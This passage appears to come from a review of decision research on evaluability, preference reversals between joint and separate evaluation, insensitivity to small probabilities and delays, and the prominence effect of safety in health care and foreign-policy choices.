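V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂)

Each weight now measures how much it matters that one value of an attribute seems better than another. The prominence effect is a change in the weights w₁ and w₂, while low evaluability means that v is flat. If v₁ is flat, changing x₁ doesn't change V, however large w₁ is.

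Asking people to rate options instead of choosing between them can also reverse their preferences, even when evaluability doesn't change. Hsee and colleagues discuss experiments by Nowlis and Simonson (1997), who showed everyone several products together (joint evaluation). People tended to choose a cheap microwave from a lesser brand, but they gave higher ratings to a more expensive one from a better brand. The difference remained when people learned the range of microwave prices.

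When the response and the number of visible options change together, it is less clear how much each contributes. Gambles are a well-known example. People often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher selling price on the second bet. They usually see both bets when choosing and think about one at a time when pricing. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004) reports two experiments in which this reversal disappeared when people saw the bets together in both tasks or separately in both. But *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* reaches the opposite conclusion, as its title indicates. Until someone reconciles these results, it would be wrong to attribute every such reversal to evaluability.

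The hypothesis also risks being circular. Low evaluability can't explain why an attribute loses influence in separate evaluation if that loss is the only sign that the attribute is hard to evaluate. Hsee therefore measured evaluability independently. After students in separate evaluation had named a salary or a price, he asked whether they had any idea how good each attribute value was. They answered on a scale from 1 ("I don't have any idea") to 4 ("I have a clear idea").

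In the hiring study, ratings of how easy each attribute was to judge averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience. In the CD study, giving people the range raised the rating for distortion from 1.98 to 2.53, while the rating for the number of discs barely changed (3.25 and 3.22). Distortion was therefore still harder to judge than the number of discs when the reversal disappeared, which suggests that a neglected attribute can start to count without people becoming experts on it.

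This answers the objection of circularity for these two studies, although students may have said they had little idea partly because they had just struggled to name a figure. For most other such reversals, researchers have assumed which attribute was hard to evaluate.

### When less looks better

The reversals so far involve trade-offs, so a person could defend either preference. Hsee (1998) removed the trade-off in *Less Is Better*. He asked 69 students what they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One seller put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and the other put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so it rose above the rim. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7 ounces. Students who saw both offered $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7 ounces.

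Few people know whether 7 ounces is a good-sized serving, but anyone can see whether a cup is full. The students seem to have used the size of the cup as a neutral point for judging the serving, which misled them because the two cups were different sizes.

In another of his studies, students who saw only one set of crockery offered $32.69 for a set of 24 intact pieces and $23.25 for a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. Students who saw both sets again offered more for the larger one. Students also considered a friend more generous for giving a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost up to $50, than for giving a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost up to $500.

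Hsee points out that nobody in these studies knowingly preferred the worse option, since the people who undervalued the larger serving had never seen the smaller one. He expects that people who work in the ice cream business would not make this mistake, because they know what 8 ounces is worth.

Public programmes can have the same structure. Hsee and colleagues imagine one programme that saves 20% of 50,000 endangered birds and another that saves 80% of 5,000. The first saves 10,000 birds and the second 4,000, but they expect people who see one programme at a time to judge the second more favourably, because 80% sounds like a lot. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) tested a similar case and found more support for saving a given number of human lives when fewer lives were at risk.

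### General evaluability theory

In *General Evaluability Theory* (2010), Hsee and Zhang go beyond reversals and ask when people react differently to different values of an attribute they care about. In their theory, this "value sensitivity" depends on evaluation mode, knowledge and the nature of the attribute.

Evaluation mode is whether people judge options jointly or separately, and knowledge is what they know about the distribution of an attribute's values. The nature of an attribute is whether people have an inborn scale for it. People can tell that a room is too cold without knowing the average room temperature or visiting a second room, but they have no inborn scale for the size of a diamond or the distortion of a CD player.

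These factors can make up for one another. Once students knew the range for distortion, it hardly mattered whether they saw one CD player or two, so knowledge could replace comparison. Sensitivity should therefore be lowest when people see one option, know little about the attribute and have no inborn scale for it.

Desvousges and colleagues (1992) asked different groups how much they would pay to prevent birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average payment by 10%. Hsee and colleagues predict that the number of birds would have affected the payments more if each person had seen all three numbers. A study by Frederick and Fischhoff (1998) supports this, because people responded much more to quantity when they valued several quantities of a good than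 when they valued only one.

Lack of knowledge may not be the only reason, however. *When is more better* (2005) argues that people are also less sensitive to amounts when they rely on feeling rather than calculation. A picture of one oil-covered bird may upset someone about as much whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are dying. If so, telling people how many birds usually die in oil ponds would help only those inclined to calculate.

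The general theory also covers people's mistakes about their own sensitivity. In distinction bias, for example, people comparing options overestimate how much the difference will matter to them later, when they have only one option.

### Do the results replicate?

The original groups were small. For example, Hsee divided 202 students among six versions of the CD study, about 34 in each. Later teams have repeated several of his experiments with more people, but the replications below do not include the CD player and television results above, which support the explanation most directly.

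*Choice Bracketing revisited* is a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the study plan before anyone collected data. It includes a repeat of the hiring study with at least 590 salary offers in each evaluation mode. In separate evaluation, offers averaged 0.47 standard deviations higher for the candidate with better grades (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.63). In joint evaluation, average offers to the two candidates were nearly equal, with a difference of 0.05 standard deviations (−0.12 to 0.21).

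Preferences shifted clearly between the two modes but did not fully reverse. The lack of a full reversal matters less than it may seem, because the experienced candidate's $2,000 lead in Hsee's joint evaluation was not statistically significant either. The hypothesis implies only that the hard-to-evaluate attribute gains influence when people can compare options. Whether it gains enough to reverse their preference depends on how important they think the attribute is and how far apart the options are.

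*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication, with 403 people, of three of the less-is-better studies. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Preference | Options seen | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 scarf over $55 coat | one | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 7 oz of ice cream over 8 oz | one | 0.74 | 0.32 |
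| 24 intact pieces over 31 | one | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 8 oz of ice cream over 7 oz | both | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 31 intact pieces over 24 | both | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The two joint-evaluation figures for the replication use a slightly different measure from the originals, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the surprising result, that people who judge the options separately value the lesser one more highly, held up in all three studies. The seemingly obvious result, that people who see both options prefer the greater one, replicated less well. For the crockery, the confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.23, so people may have had no preference for the larger set.

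Perhaps some people didn't want to deal with nine broken cups and saucers. But the hiring study's results were much the same, with a strong effect in separate evaluation and roughly a tie in joint evaluation. Seeing the options together seems to reliably reduce the influence of the easy attribute, but it doesn't reliably lead people to choose the option that is better on the more important one.

Complete reversals still occur. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* compared a more effective charity with one that had a lower overhead ratio, which is the share of its money that goes on administration. People who saw only one charity gave 63% more, on average, if it was the one with the lower overhead ratio. People who saw both gave about three times as much to the more effective one. The experiment had only about 110 participants, but the reversal was large.

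### Other explanations, and larger sets of options

The best evidence for evaluability comes from experiments that changed only what people knew. The evidence is weaker when researchers decided afterwards that one attribute must have been hard to evaluate, because other explanations often fit as well.

In an early example of a preference reversal (Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, 1992), people imagined a dispute with a neighbour and judged possible settlements. When they compared two settlements, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Hsee and colleagues suggest that $600 is hard to judge by itself, whereas it is easy to see that a settlement is unequal.

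Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998) proposed that people feel they should take the extra money but want to be treated equally, and that they follow their wants more easily when they see only one option. Hsee and colleagues call this an appealing alternative for disputes of this kind, but they object that for many attributes, such as grades and programming experience, nobody can say in advance which one people want and which one they feel they should choose. The proposal also doesn't explain why information about an attribute's range can eliminate a preference reversal.

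Hsee acknowledges that the way people calculate could also produce the same result. Suppose the value of a sum is its square root, so that each extra dollar adds a little less satisfaction than the one before. People who judge the settlements separately value $600 at 24.5 and $500 at 22.4, a difference of 2.1. If they compare the settlements, they may instead start from the $100 difference and value that at 10. Their own payoff then counts for much more in joint evaluation, even if they have no trouble judging $600.

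In four studies reported in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia found that people average the items in a bundle when they see it alone and add them up when they see it beside another bundle. A job at a little-known credit union therefore weakens a CV that also lists Goldman Sachs, unless the reader has another CV to compare. The same effect could explain the crockery result, since broken saucers would lower a set's average while the extra intact pieces would raise its total. The effect can't explain the CD player result, because learning the range of distortion adds nothing to the bundle.

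Evaluability explains some reversals poorly. In an experiment with 273 participants, *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* found that people who saw one student selling sweets for a fundraiser were more willing to buy if the student was close to the goal, but people who saw two students preferred to buy from the one further from it. The evaluability hypothesis takes as given whether people prefer more or less of an attribute, so a comparison should make it easier to see who is closer without changing whether being close is a reason to buy, as it did here.

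Nearly all of this research uses one or two options, while the hospital manager has five. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option to the usual pairs changed the preference reversal in two experiments. This is unsurprising, because two options show only which value is better, while people may treat a larger set as showing the range of values, even if its options are unusual.

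Suppose the manager compares two plans with a 0.5% and a 2% chance of serious failure. If she treats these as the range, 2% is the worst value and scores 0. If the system then adds a plan with a 10% chance, 2% scores (10 − 2) ÷ (10 − 0.5), or about 0.84, and seems nearly as good as the best plan. The extra plan has made the 2% figure easier to evaluate, but only relative to the other plans. The manager still doesn't know whether 2% is acceptable for a project like hers.

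## Are probabilities and delays especially hard to evaluate?

Two of the hospital manager's four figures, the chance of a serious failure and the date when harm would appear, seem likely to be hard to evaluate. Few people have seen enough failure probabilities to know which are typical, and nobody has an inborn scale for them. Everyone knows how long three months is, but people may still pay little attention to the length of a delay when they have other things to consider.

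### Chances that all seem small

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant. Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect* that each person considered only one risk, and that the average premium people would pay for insurance was the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. It was also much the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

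If the accident would cost someone $1 million, her expected loss (the probability times the cost) is $10, $1 and 10 cents for the first three risks. A $5 premium would be half the expected loss for the first risk and 50 times the expected loss for the third.

It may seem odd that people find probabilities hard to evaluate, because everyone knows the best and worst possible values. A chance of disaster can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1. But if we put these limits into the sloping evaluation function from the previous section, we get

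v(p) = (p − 1) ÷ (0 − 1) = 1 − p

so the three plants score 0.99999, 0.999999 and 0.9999999. On a scale that runs all the way to certain disaster, they all seem nearly perfect. People would need to know the much narrower range of risks that real chemical plants pose.

This differs slightly from the problem with the music dictionaries, where the number of entries seemed neither good nor bad. Someone who reads "1 in 100,000" thinks the risk is small, and a small risk is good. The manager might therefore find a 2% chance of failure mildly reassuring if she sees it alone, even though another plan has a quarter of the risk.

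Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman also compared the plant with other dangers, such as dying in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart. They need descriptions of other situations, on the same probability scale, that evoke their own feelings of risk. For example, someone who has a good sense of how dangerous it feels to drive on an icy road can judge the plant against that drive once she learns where it falls on the scale.

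Showing people two small risks together does not help them compare the risks as much as one might expect. Sunstein reviews several surveys that asked the same person about more than one risk. In one, by Jones-Lee and colleagues (1985), over 40% of people would pay the same to reduce a risk of death even when its probability varied a lot. In another (1995), people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut is worth about three times as much in standard theory. In a survey about hazardous waste, people offered less for larger reductions in risk.

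With Hsee's CD players, by contrast, sound quality counted once people could see both options. The survey respondents had a harder task. A person who sees reductions of 4 and 12 in 100,000 side by side knows which is better, but she also has to decide how much more to pay for it, and both still seem small. The manager would have the same trouble deciding how many weeks of delay to accept for a 0.5% chance of failure instead of a 2% chance.

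These surveys asked about hypothetical payments, and people may give more attention to small risks when they face them in real life. Sunstein notes that dangerous jobs tend to pay more and that car prices reflect differences in the risk of serious harm. He suggests that a few people who notice small differences can change prices for everyone else, but that wouldn't help a manager who decides alone.

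Ignoring a small risk can also be sensible. Sunstein thinks an individual may be right to ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk, but a regulator shouldn't ignore it if 200 million people face it, because about 400 of them will be harmed. The same applies to someone who approves many plans. If she approves 200 plans that each have a 2% chance of serious failure, she should expect four failures, compared with one if the chance is 0.5%.

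### Treating a small risk as zero

People who are insensitive to probability may do too little or too much about a small risk. In a laboratory insurance experiment by McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), many people bid nothing to protect themselves against an unlikely loss, while others bid far more than the expected loss. Sunstein interprets this as a threshold below which people treat a risk as zero. He also cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seatbelt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million.

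An average can hide this pattern. If half of a group offers nothing and the other half offers $20, the average is $10, an amount nobody offered. The flat premiums in the chemical plant experiments might therefore reflect a similar mix of unworried and worried people at each level of risk.

Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, also found that many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts, whether they knew the exact probability of a loss or had only ambiguous information about it. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people offered nothing, and those who offered something offered more. A thousandfold increase in the ambiguous probability had almost no effect on what people would pay. The amount depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was.

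Some people don't consider probability at all. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment on risky management decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for information about probabilities. When the experimenters gave another group precise probabilities, fewer than 20% used the word "probability" while thinking aloud. The second result is more relevant to the manager, who is shown the chance of failure but could still leave it out of her reasoning.

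### When the outcome is frightening

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a hypothetical experiment. Some were told they might lose $20, and others that they might get a painful but harmless electric shock. The median payments were as follows.

| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

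People facing the penalty would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of it as to avoid a 1% chance, while people facing the shock would pay only 1.4 times as much.

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky decisions, can't easily explain this difference. In the theory, a person multiplies the value of an outcome by a decision weight π(p), which depends on the probability p. If her payment is roughly proportional to the result, then

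payment at 99% ÷ payment at 1% = π(0.99) ÷ π(0.01)

The value of the outcome cancels out, so the ratio should be about the same for the shock and the penalty. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that strong emotions draw people's attention to the outcome and away from its probability, which Sunstein calls probability neglect.

However, a person can easily work out that 1% of a $20 penalty is 20 cents, whereas a shock has no price to multiply by 1%. She may have given the probability little weight because she had no sum to do, rather than because she was afraid.

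A second experiment avoids this problem by using cancer as the outcome throughout. Sunstein asked 83 law students in Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Some students read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Sunstein and Zeckhauser later repeated the experiment at Harvard. The table shows average payments.

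| Students | Description | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago | vivid | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard | plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard | vivid | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

The tenfold difference in risk never produced close to a tenfold difference in payment. It mattered less when the description was vivid, but the evidence for this effect is weak. In Chicago, the difference between the two ratios could easily be due to chance. At Harvard, the averages for the smaller risk came from groups of only 19 and 15 students.

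The answer sheet may also have exaggerated the effect. Students ticked one of seven amounts, up to "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $200 to eliminate the smaller risk couldn't name a sum ten times as high for the larger one. Vivid descriptions raised payments for the smaller risk, which left less room for payments to increase for the larger one.

Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman (1998) also found that people reacted to radiation from nuclear waste in the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. The study compared nuclear waste, which makes people angry, with radon, which seeps into houses naturally and generally does not anger them. Whether the radiation came from nuclear waste or radon affected people's reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

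Feelings don't always determine what people do, though. In a study of risky investments that Sunstein describes, people's worry hardly changed with the probability of a loss, but the prices they would pay did. The manager could perhaps also take probability into account in her decisions if her plans stated the cost of a failure in dollars.

Her plans could describe the same failure as "data integrity issues" or as a patient receiving someone else's medicine. With the first description, she might ignore the risk whether its probability was 0.5% or 2%. With the second, she might refuse to accept it at either probability. In both cases, the difference between 0.5% and 2% would not affect her decision.

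### Why 98% can seem better than all of them

In their review of high-stakes decisions, Kunreuther and colleagues describe an experiment by Slovic and others on new airport safety equipment. One group rated equipment that would certainly save 150 lives in some circumstances. Other groups rated equipment that would save a percentage of those lives, from 85% to 98%. People who saw only one version gave higher ratings to every percentage above 90% than to saving all 150 lives.

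Saving 98% of 150 lives means saving 147, so these people gave a better rating to equipment that would let three more people die. Less looks better here for the same reason as with Hsee's ice cream. Few people know how many lives airport equipment usually saves, so 150 is hard to evaluate, but anyone can see that 98% is close to the maximum of 100%. The review also attributes the result to affect, the good feeling people have about a phrase like "98% success rate".

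Percentages therefore make it easy to tell whether a value is good, but they may not help people see how much better one value is than another. A 2% chance of failure is a 98% chance of success, and a 0.5% chance of failure is a 99.5% chance of success, so both sound excellent. If the manager sees only one of these plans, she may like its safety figure for the same reason people liked the equipment that saved 98%.

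### When probability counts for more

However, people do give probability considerable weight in some choices. When they choose between bets, they often care more about the chance of winning than about the prize. Probability was also the primary attribute for medical treatments in the second experiment by Selart and colleagues.

Their first experiment, on effectiveness and pain relief, provides some less direct evidence. Half of the students were told that every treatment worked in only 25% of cases, which couldn't make one treatment better than another. Yet in these students' ratings, effectiveness had only 2.32 times the weight of pain relief, compared with 4.25 times for students who were given no probability. Selart and colleagues had predicted this because they expected probability to become the most important attribute and so reduce the extra weight on effectiveness.

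The two groups' matching answers also differed (1.52 and 1.85), so comparing each group's ratings with its own matching answers is fairer. On the same measure as θ, the prominence effect was 0.44 without the probability and about 0.66 with it, so the effect was weaker with the probability but still present. With only 16 students in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

One reason probability would matter so much here and so little in the chemical plant experiments is the size of the probabilities. On the sloping evaluation function, a change from 40% to 60% moves v by 0.2, while a change from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 moves it by 0.000009. Another is that participants in Selart's second experiment saw two treatments at a time, with both attributes on a scale from 0 to 100. Probability can therefore have a large weight even when people can hardly distinguish the particular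 values they see.

Prospect theory implies that people give small probabilities too much weight. This is consistent with the chemical plant results, because a person can overweight two small probabilities and still fail to distinguish them. Suppose she treats a risk of 1 in 100,000 as if it were 1 in 1,000, and a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 as if it were 1 in 2,000. She overweights the first risk by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 5,000. The first risk is 100 times as large as the second, but she would pay only about twice as much to get rid of it.

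The $20 penalty shows the same combination. At 1%, the expected loss is 20 cents, so the median payment of $1 was five times too high. At 99%, it is $19.80, so the median payment of $18 was slightly too low.

Prospect theory also includes a certainty effect. People will pay much more to reduce a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, although both reductions are one percentage point. If the manager's AI system offered a plan with no chance of failure, safety might then count for a great deal.

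Overweighting can't explain why many people pay nothing for insurance. They seem to dismiss the risk as too small to think about before they give it any weight. Schade and colleagues found that which reaction someone has may depend largely on how worried they are. So people's insensitivity to differences between small risks doesn't imply that they underreact to those risks.

### Discounting a delay and ignoring its length

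Delays raise a similar question. People discount a later outcome when they give it less weight than the same outcome today. They can also be insensitive to time, giving similar weight to outcomes at different later dates. For example, someone who values $80 in a year at $60 today is discounting. If she also values $80 in three months at $60 today, she is ignoring the difference between three months and a year.

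Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, separate the two with the function

f(t) = exp(−(at)^b)

where f(t) is the share of its present value that an outcome keeps after a delay of t. The parameter a measures impatience, and b measures sensitivity to time. If b = 1, this is ordinary compound discounting, in which value falls by the same percentage in each equal period. As b approaches 0, all later dates get nearly the same weight.

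The table shows what $100 is worth today to two people who are equally impatient (a = 0.5 per year) but differ in sensitivity.

| Delay | b = 1 | b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | $95 | $71 |
| 2 years | $37 | $37 |
| 10 years | $0.67 | $17 |

The two agree at two years because *at* = 1 there, and 1 raised to any power is 1. The less sensitive person discounts more before that point and less after it. Insensitivity to time therefore makes people value the near future too little and the far future too much, at least by the standard of compound discounting.

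In the first of four experiments, Ebert and Prelec asked 309 people what sum today would be as attractive as an $80 prize delayed by between one day and one year. The time-sensitivity parameter b was 0.35 among people who saw only one delay and 0.57 among those who saw all five. Seeing several delays made people more sensitive to time, but their answers were still far from compound discounting.

This looks like the difference between separate and joint evaluation, so Ebert and Prelec checked whether evaluability could explain it. They told some people that winners received the prize after one day, one week, one month, three months or one year. A similar sentence about the range had reversed preferences for Hsee's CD players, but this one had almost no effect on people who saw one delay. Their average valuation was $69.93 with the sentence and $69.24 without it. So not knowing the range is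 probably not the main problem. Ebert and Prelec think people don't pay much attention to time unless something leads them to.

Their other experiments support this. In one, 100 students rated 15 restaurant vouchers that differed in the restaurant, the size of the meal and the date from which they could use the voucher. The value of b was 0.60 for students with unlimited time and 0.27 for students with one minute. The date was the most influential attribute for students with unlimited time, but those with one minute gave it less weight and seemed to rely more on the restaurant.

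One might have expected the opposite. Under a lexicographic rule, the most important attribute is the last one that a person in a hurry should give up. These students apparently let go of an attribute that would have mattered most to them if they had taken longer. (The shift towards the restaurant was less clear when the analysis included 23 students who preferred to wait for their meals.)

In the last two experiments, students rated vouchers for an online shop. An instruction to consistently take the arrival date into account raised b from 0.23 to 0.43. Showing the delay as a row of slashes, one for every two weeks, raised it from 0.44 to 0.57. Using the same kind of instruction and slashes for the voucher's dollar value did not increase its influence, even when the date already mattered more than the money, so people seem to notice money without help.

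In each of the last three experiments, b changed but a did not change significantly, so the students did not become more or less patient. This helps in interpreting other evidence about short-sightedness, such as the examples Kunreuther, Meyer and their co-authors give of people who don't make their houses more resistant to disasters or don't buy energy-saving appliances. A homeowner who won't pay for storm shutters may be impatient, but she may also make little distinction between a storm next year and one in ten years, or assume that no storm will come.

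Ebert and Prelec studied rewards, mostly with students and with delays of up to 18 months. People may think differently about harm, especially harm to others. If the results carry over, the manager may give too little weight to harm a month away and treat harm one year away almost the same as harm three years away, but she will not ignore a failure just because its effects would appear later.

### What people are likely to drop

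The claim that people ignore probabilistic and delayed attributes is therefore too broad. It holds best for differences between small probabilities, when a person sees one option at a time and has no familiar risk to compare it with. If she sees several options together, she can tell which is safest, but she may still treat a large difference in risk as a small one when weighing it against cost or time. People often give larger probabilities a lot of weight, and they may strongly prefer a plan that promises certainty.

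Differences between later dates are harder to evaluate than whether an outcome is delayed at all. Delays are more likely to be especially hard to evaluate when people are in a hurry or see only one date. The restaurant vouchers suggest that a date can be hard to evaluate even for someone who considers it important.

In either case, the harm itself can still affect the decision when the figures no longer do. A manager frightened of losing patient records might reject every plan with any chance of it, while a manager who is not frightened might approve the first plan that meets her deadline. Neither decision would change if the system were wrong and the true chance of failure were four times as high.

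## When does safety win against other attributes, and when does it lose?

Safety seems to get too much weight in the prominence example and almost none in the evaluability example. In the road safety problem, most people chose the programme that saved more lives, even though hardly any answers in the matching task favoured it. But people would pay about the same to insure against a chemical accident whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000,000.

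People who chose between the road programmes saw both death tolls, so they could easily tell which was lower, but people who priced the insurance saw one tiny probability and had nothing to compare it with. The prominence effect can explain the choices between road programmes, and low evaluability can explain the insurance prices, so the results don't conflict. But neither theory predicts when people will treat safety as the primary attribute.

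### Safety against cost in health care

Safety wins easily when the alternative is saving money. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) asked 1,217 Swedish adults to compare treatments for about 1,000 cancer patients who would otherwise die within a year. One treatment cost 1 million Swedish kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients immediately. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally attractive. A second pair of treatments was for about 300 people bedridden with a slipped disc. One left 2% of them paralysed from the waist down, and the other paralysed nobody.

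Later in the survey, everyone chose between the treatments they had made equal. The researchers also gave the survey to 131 members of an international society for people who study or set health care priorities. The table shows how many chose the safer, more expensive treatment.

| Participants | Cancer | Slipped disc |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish adults | 90% of 660 | 94% of 844 |
| Experts | 81% of 107 | 86% of 113 |

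Across both pairs, the public chose the safer treatment 92% of the time and the experts 84%. Experts with experience of setting priorities chose it about as often as the other experts did, so experience doesn't seem to remove the effect.

The numbers in the table are smaller than the full samples because Persson and colleagues excluded anyone who priced the safer treatment no higher than the risky one. This removed 46% of the Swedish adults from the cancer comparison. They suspect that most of these people were protesting against putting a price on health. If so, the results describe only people willing to name a price, and those who refused might have favoured safety even more strongly.

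The study also has the same problem with ties as Slovic's original experiments. Suppose someone writes 1.5 million kronor for the safer cancer treatment. It then costs an extra 500,000 kronor for each of 1,000 patients and prevents 10 deaths, which works out at

500 million kronor ÷ 10 = 50 million kronor per death prevented.

By her own answer, this is the most she would pay, so choosing the safer treatment at that price doesn't show that she would pay 60 million. Persson and colleagues accept that they measured how common the effect is, not how large. They expect people would tolerate a substantial further rise in cost, but they did not test this.

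If they are right, the extra weight on safety could lead to more deaths. Suppose a screening programme could prevent a death for 10 million kronor. Spending 500 million kronor on screening would prevent 50 deaths, while the same amount prevents 10 among the cancer patients. If a health service bought the safer treatment instead because nobody dies from it, 40 more people would die overall, but none of those deaths would appear in the description of either treatment.

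Persson and colleagues think this helps explain why health services neglect such opportunity costs, meaning the benefits they give up by spending money on one thing instead of another. But the participants had a partial excuse, because nobody told them what else the money would buy, and they may have doubted that a saving on cancer treatment would go to other patients.

### The pull of zero

In both pairs, one treatment had no risk of the serious complication. Persson and colleagues suggest that the effect might have been weaker if the risks had been 1% and 2%. They cite Zhang and Slovic (2019), who found that people strongly preferred options that offered a chance of no deaths, even when the expected number of deaths was relatively high.

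Suppose 100 people are in danger. Under Plan A, 50 of them die. Under Plan B, there is a 40% chance that nobody dies and a 60% chance that all 100 die, so the expected number of deaths is 0.6 × 100 = 60. Someone who chooses Plan B because it might save everyone accepts 10 more deaths on average. As with the expensive cancer treatment, wanting perfect safety leads to a worse result.

Prospect theory can explain some choices like this without giving zero a special role. According to the theory, each additional loss matters less than the one before, so an increase from 50 deaths to 100 feels smaller than an increase from none to 50. People who feel this way often gamble to avoid a certain loss.

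Zhang and Slovic suggested prominence as the explanation, because a person can easily defend an option under which possibly nobody dies. But zero is also unusually easy to evaluate. Few people know whether a 1% death rate is high for a cancer treatment, but 0% is clearly the best possible rate.

The effect appeared when the descriptions counted deaths but not when they counted lives saved. Prominence doesn't obviously predict this, since saving everyone should be just as easy to defend as letting nobody die. Evaluability might, because "nobody dies" is plainly the best possible result, but readers can't tell how good "100 people live" is unless they remember how many were in danger.

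The appeal of zero risk can't be the only reason that safety wins in choice, because hundreds of people died each year under both road safety programmes. But it may have made the majorities in the Swedish study larger than they would be for real treatments, which usually carry some risk.

### Whose safety comes first?

In those examples, safety competed only with money. In foreign policy, a government may have to weigh its own citizens' safety against the lives of people abroad, so calling safety the primary attribute isn't enough.

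In his original work on choices between equal options, Slovic speculated that a government would choose an alliance better for defence over one better for trade if it found the two about equally good. Slovic (2016), in *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human Rights*, applies the same idea to genocide. He hypothesizes that humanitarian values weaken or even collapse when governments have to weigh them against national security, because security is the easiest aim to justify.

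President Obama called preventing atrocities a "core moral responsibility" of the United States. In 2013, when the war in Syria had killed some 80,000 people, he said his bottom line had to be American security. A leader can sincerely hold both aims, because a speech about either one doesn't require her to say how much of it she would give up for the other. She has to make that trade-off when she decides whether to send troops, and then justify the decision to the public and Congress. Delaney and Slovic suggest in *Countering the Prominence Effect* that thoughts of security draw leaders' attention away from foreign lives without their noticing.

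This is a plausible explanation of why the aim that decides a choice may differ from the aims people profess, but the evidence is indirect. Delaney and Slovic rely on historical cases and on psychological research that did not test foreign policy decisions. One study they cite, by Shnabel and colleagues, found that people try to meet their need for safety before they try to maintain a moral self-image.

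Obama's case also doesn't fit the hypothesis neatly. He called keeping Americans safe his "most important obligation", so he put security first in his speeches as well as in his decisions. A prominence effect would mean that he accepted less risk to Americans when he made the decision than he would have accepted in a matching task to save the same number of Syrians, but the historical record doesn't contain his answer to such a task.

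Governments may have other reasons not to intervene. Wexler (2015), in *Valuing Foreign Lives in Genocides & Mass Atrocities*, points out that the United Nations Charter restricts the use of force and that Russia and China blocked authorisation for an intervention in Syria. Presidents also risk political damage at home and abroad. The Obama administration intervened to protect the Yazidis in Iraq but not people in the Central African Republic. Wexler suggests that one possible reason is that a full weighing of advantages and disadvantages favoured staying out.

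Even if leaders' inaction is mainly psychological, prominence might not be the cause. In 2016 Slovic argued that senior officials were well informed and had not become numb to large death tolls, so something more than numbness must explain their inaction. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, connects numbness and prominence more closely, suggesting that numbness to mass suffering leaves people's limited attention free for more immediate concerns, such as the cost of a rescue. Leaders could therefore fail to protect foreign lives because they rank them below other concerns, or because a figure like 400,000 deaths means little to them. The second explanation is closer to a problem of evaluability.

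One episode favours the second explanation. Gregory and Slovic, in *Decision Making to Prevent Genocide*, observe that the United States took military action after vivid images of children suffering from chemical attacks in Syria, although years of rising death tolls had not led to a similar response. The images presumably didn't make national security any less important to the president, but they may have made the harm to Syrians easier to feel. (Chemical weapons also broke an international taboo, so the images may not have been the decisive difference.)

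Gregory and Slovic also ran workshops with ambassadors and State Department staff, who identified five kinds of aim that bear on intervention: national security, the protection of lives, economic cost, the country's reputation and regional stability. Costs are easy to express in dollars, but national security is hard to define, let alone measure. If security nonetheless wins, an attribute can dominate a choice without a clear figure, as long as leaders believe that one option is safer for their country.

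### Foreign patients in an experiment

The experimental evidence about foreign lives is better, though it doesn't involve national security. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, described a medical project that would treat six patients in the United States and another that would treat six in Poland. Participants who saw only one project rated the two about equally, at 70 and 72 out of 100. Of those who rated both, 19 rated the American project higher, 20 rated the Polish project higher and 26 rated them the same. But when other participants had to choose one project, 57 of 67 chose the American one.

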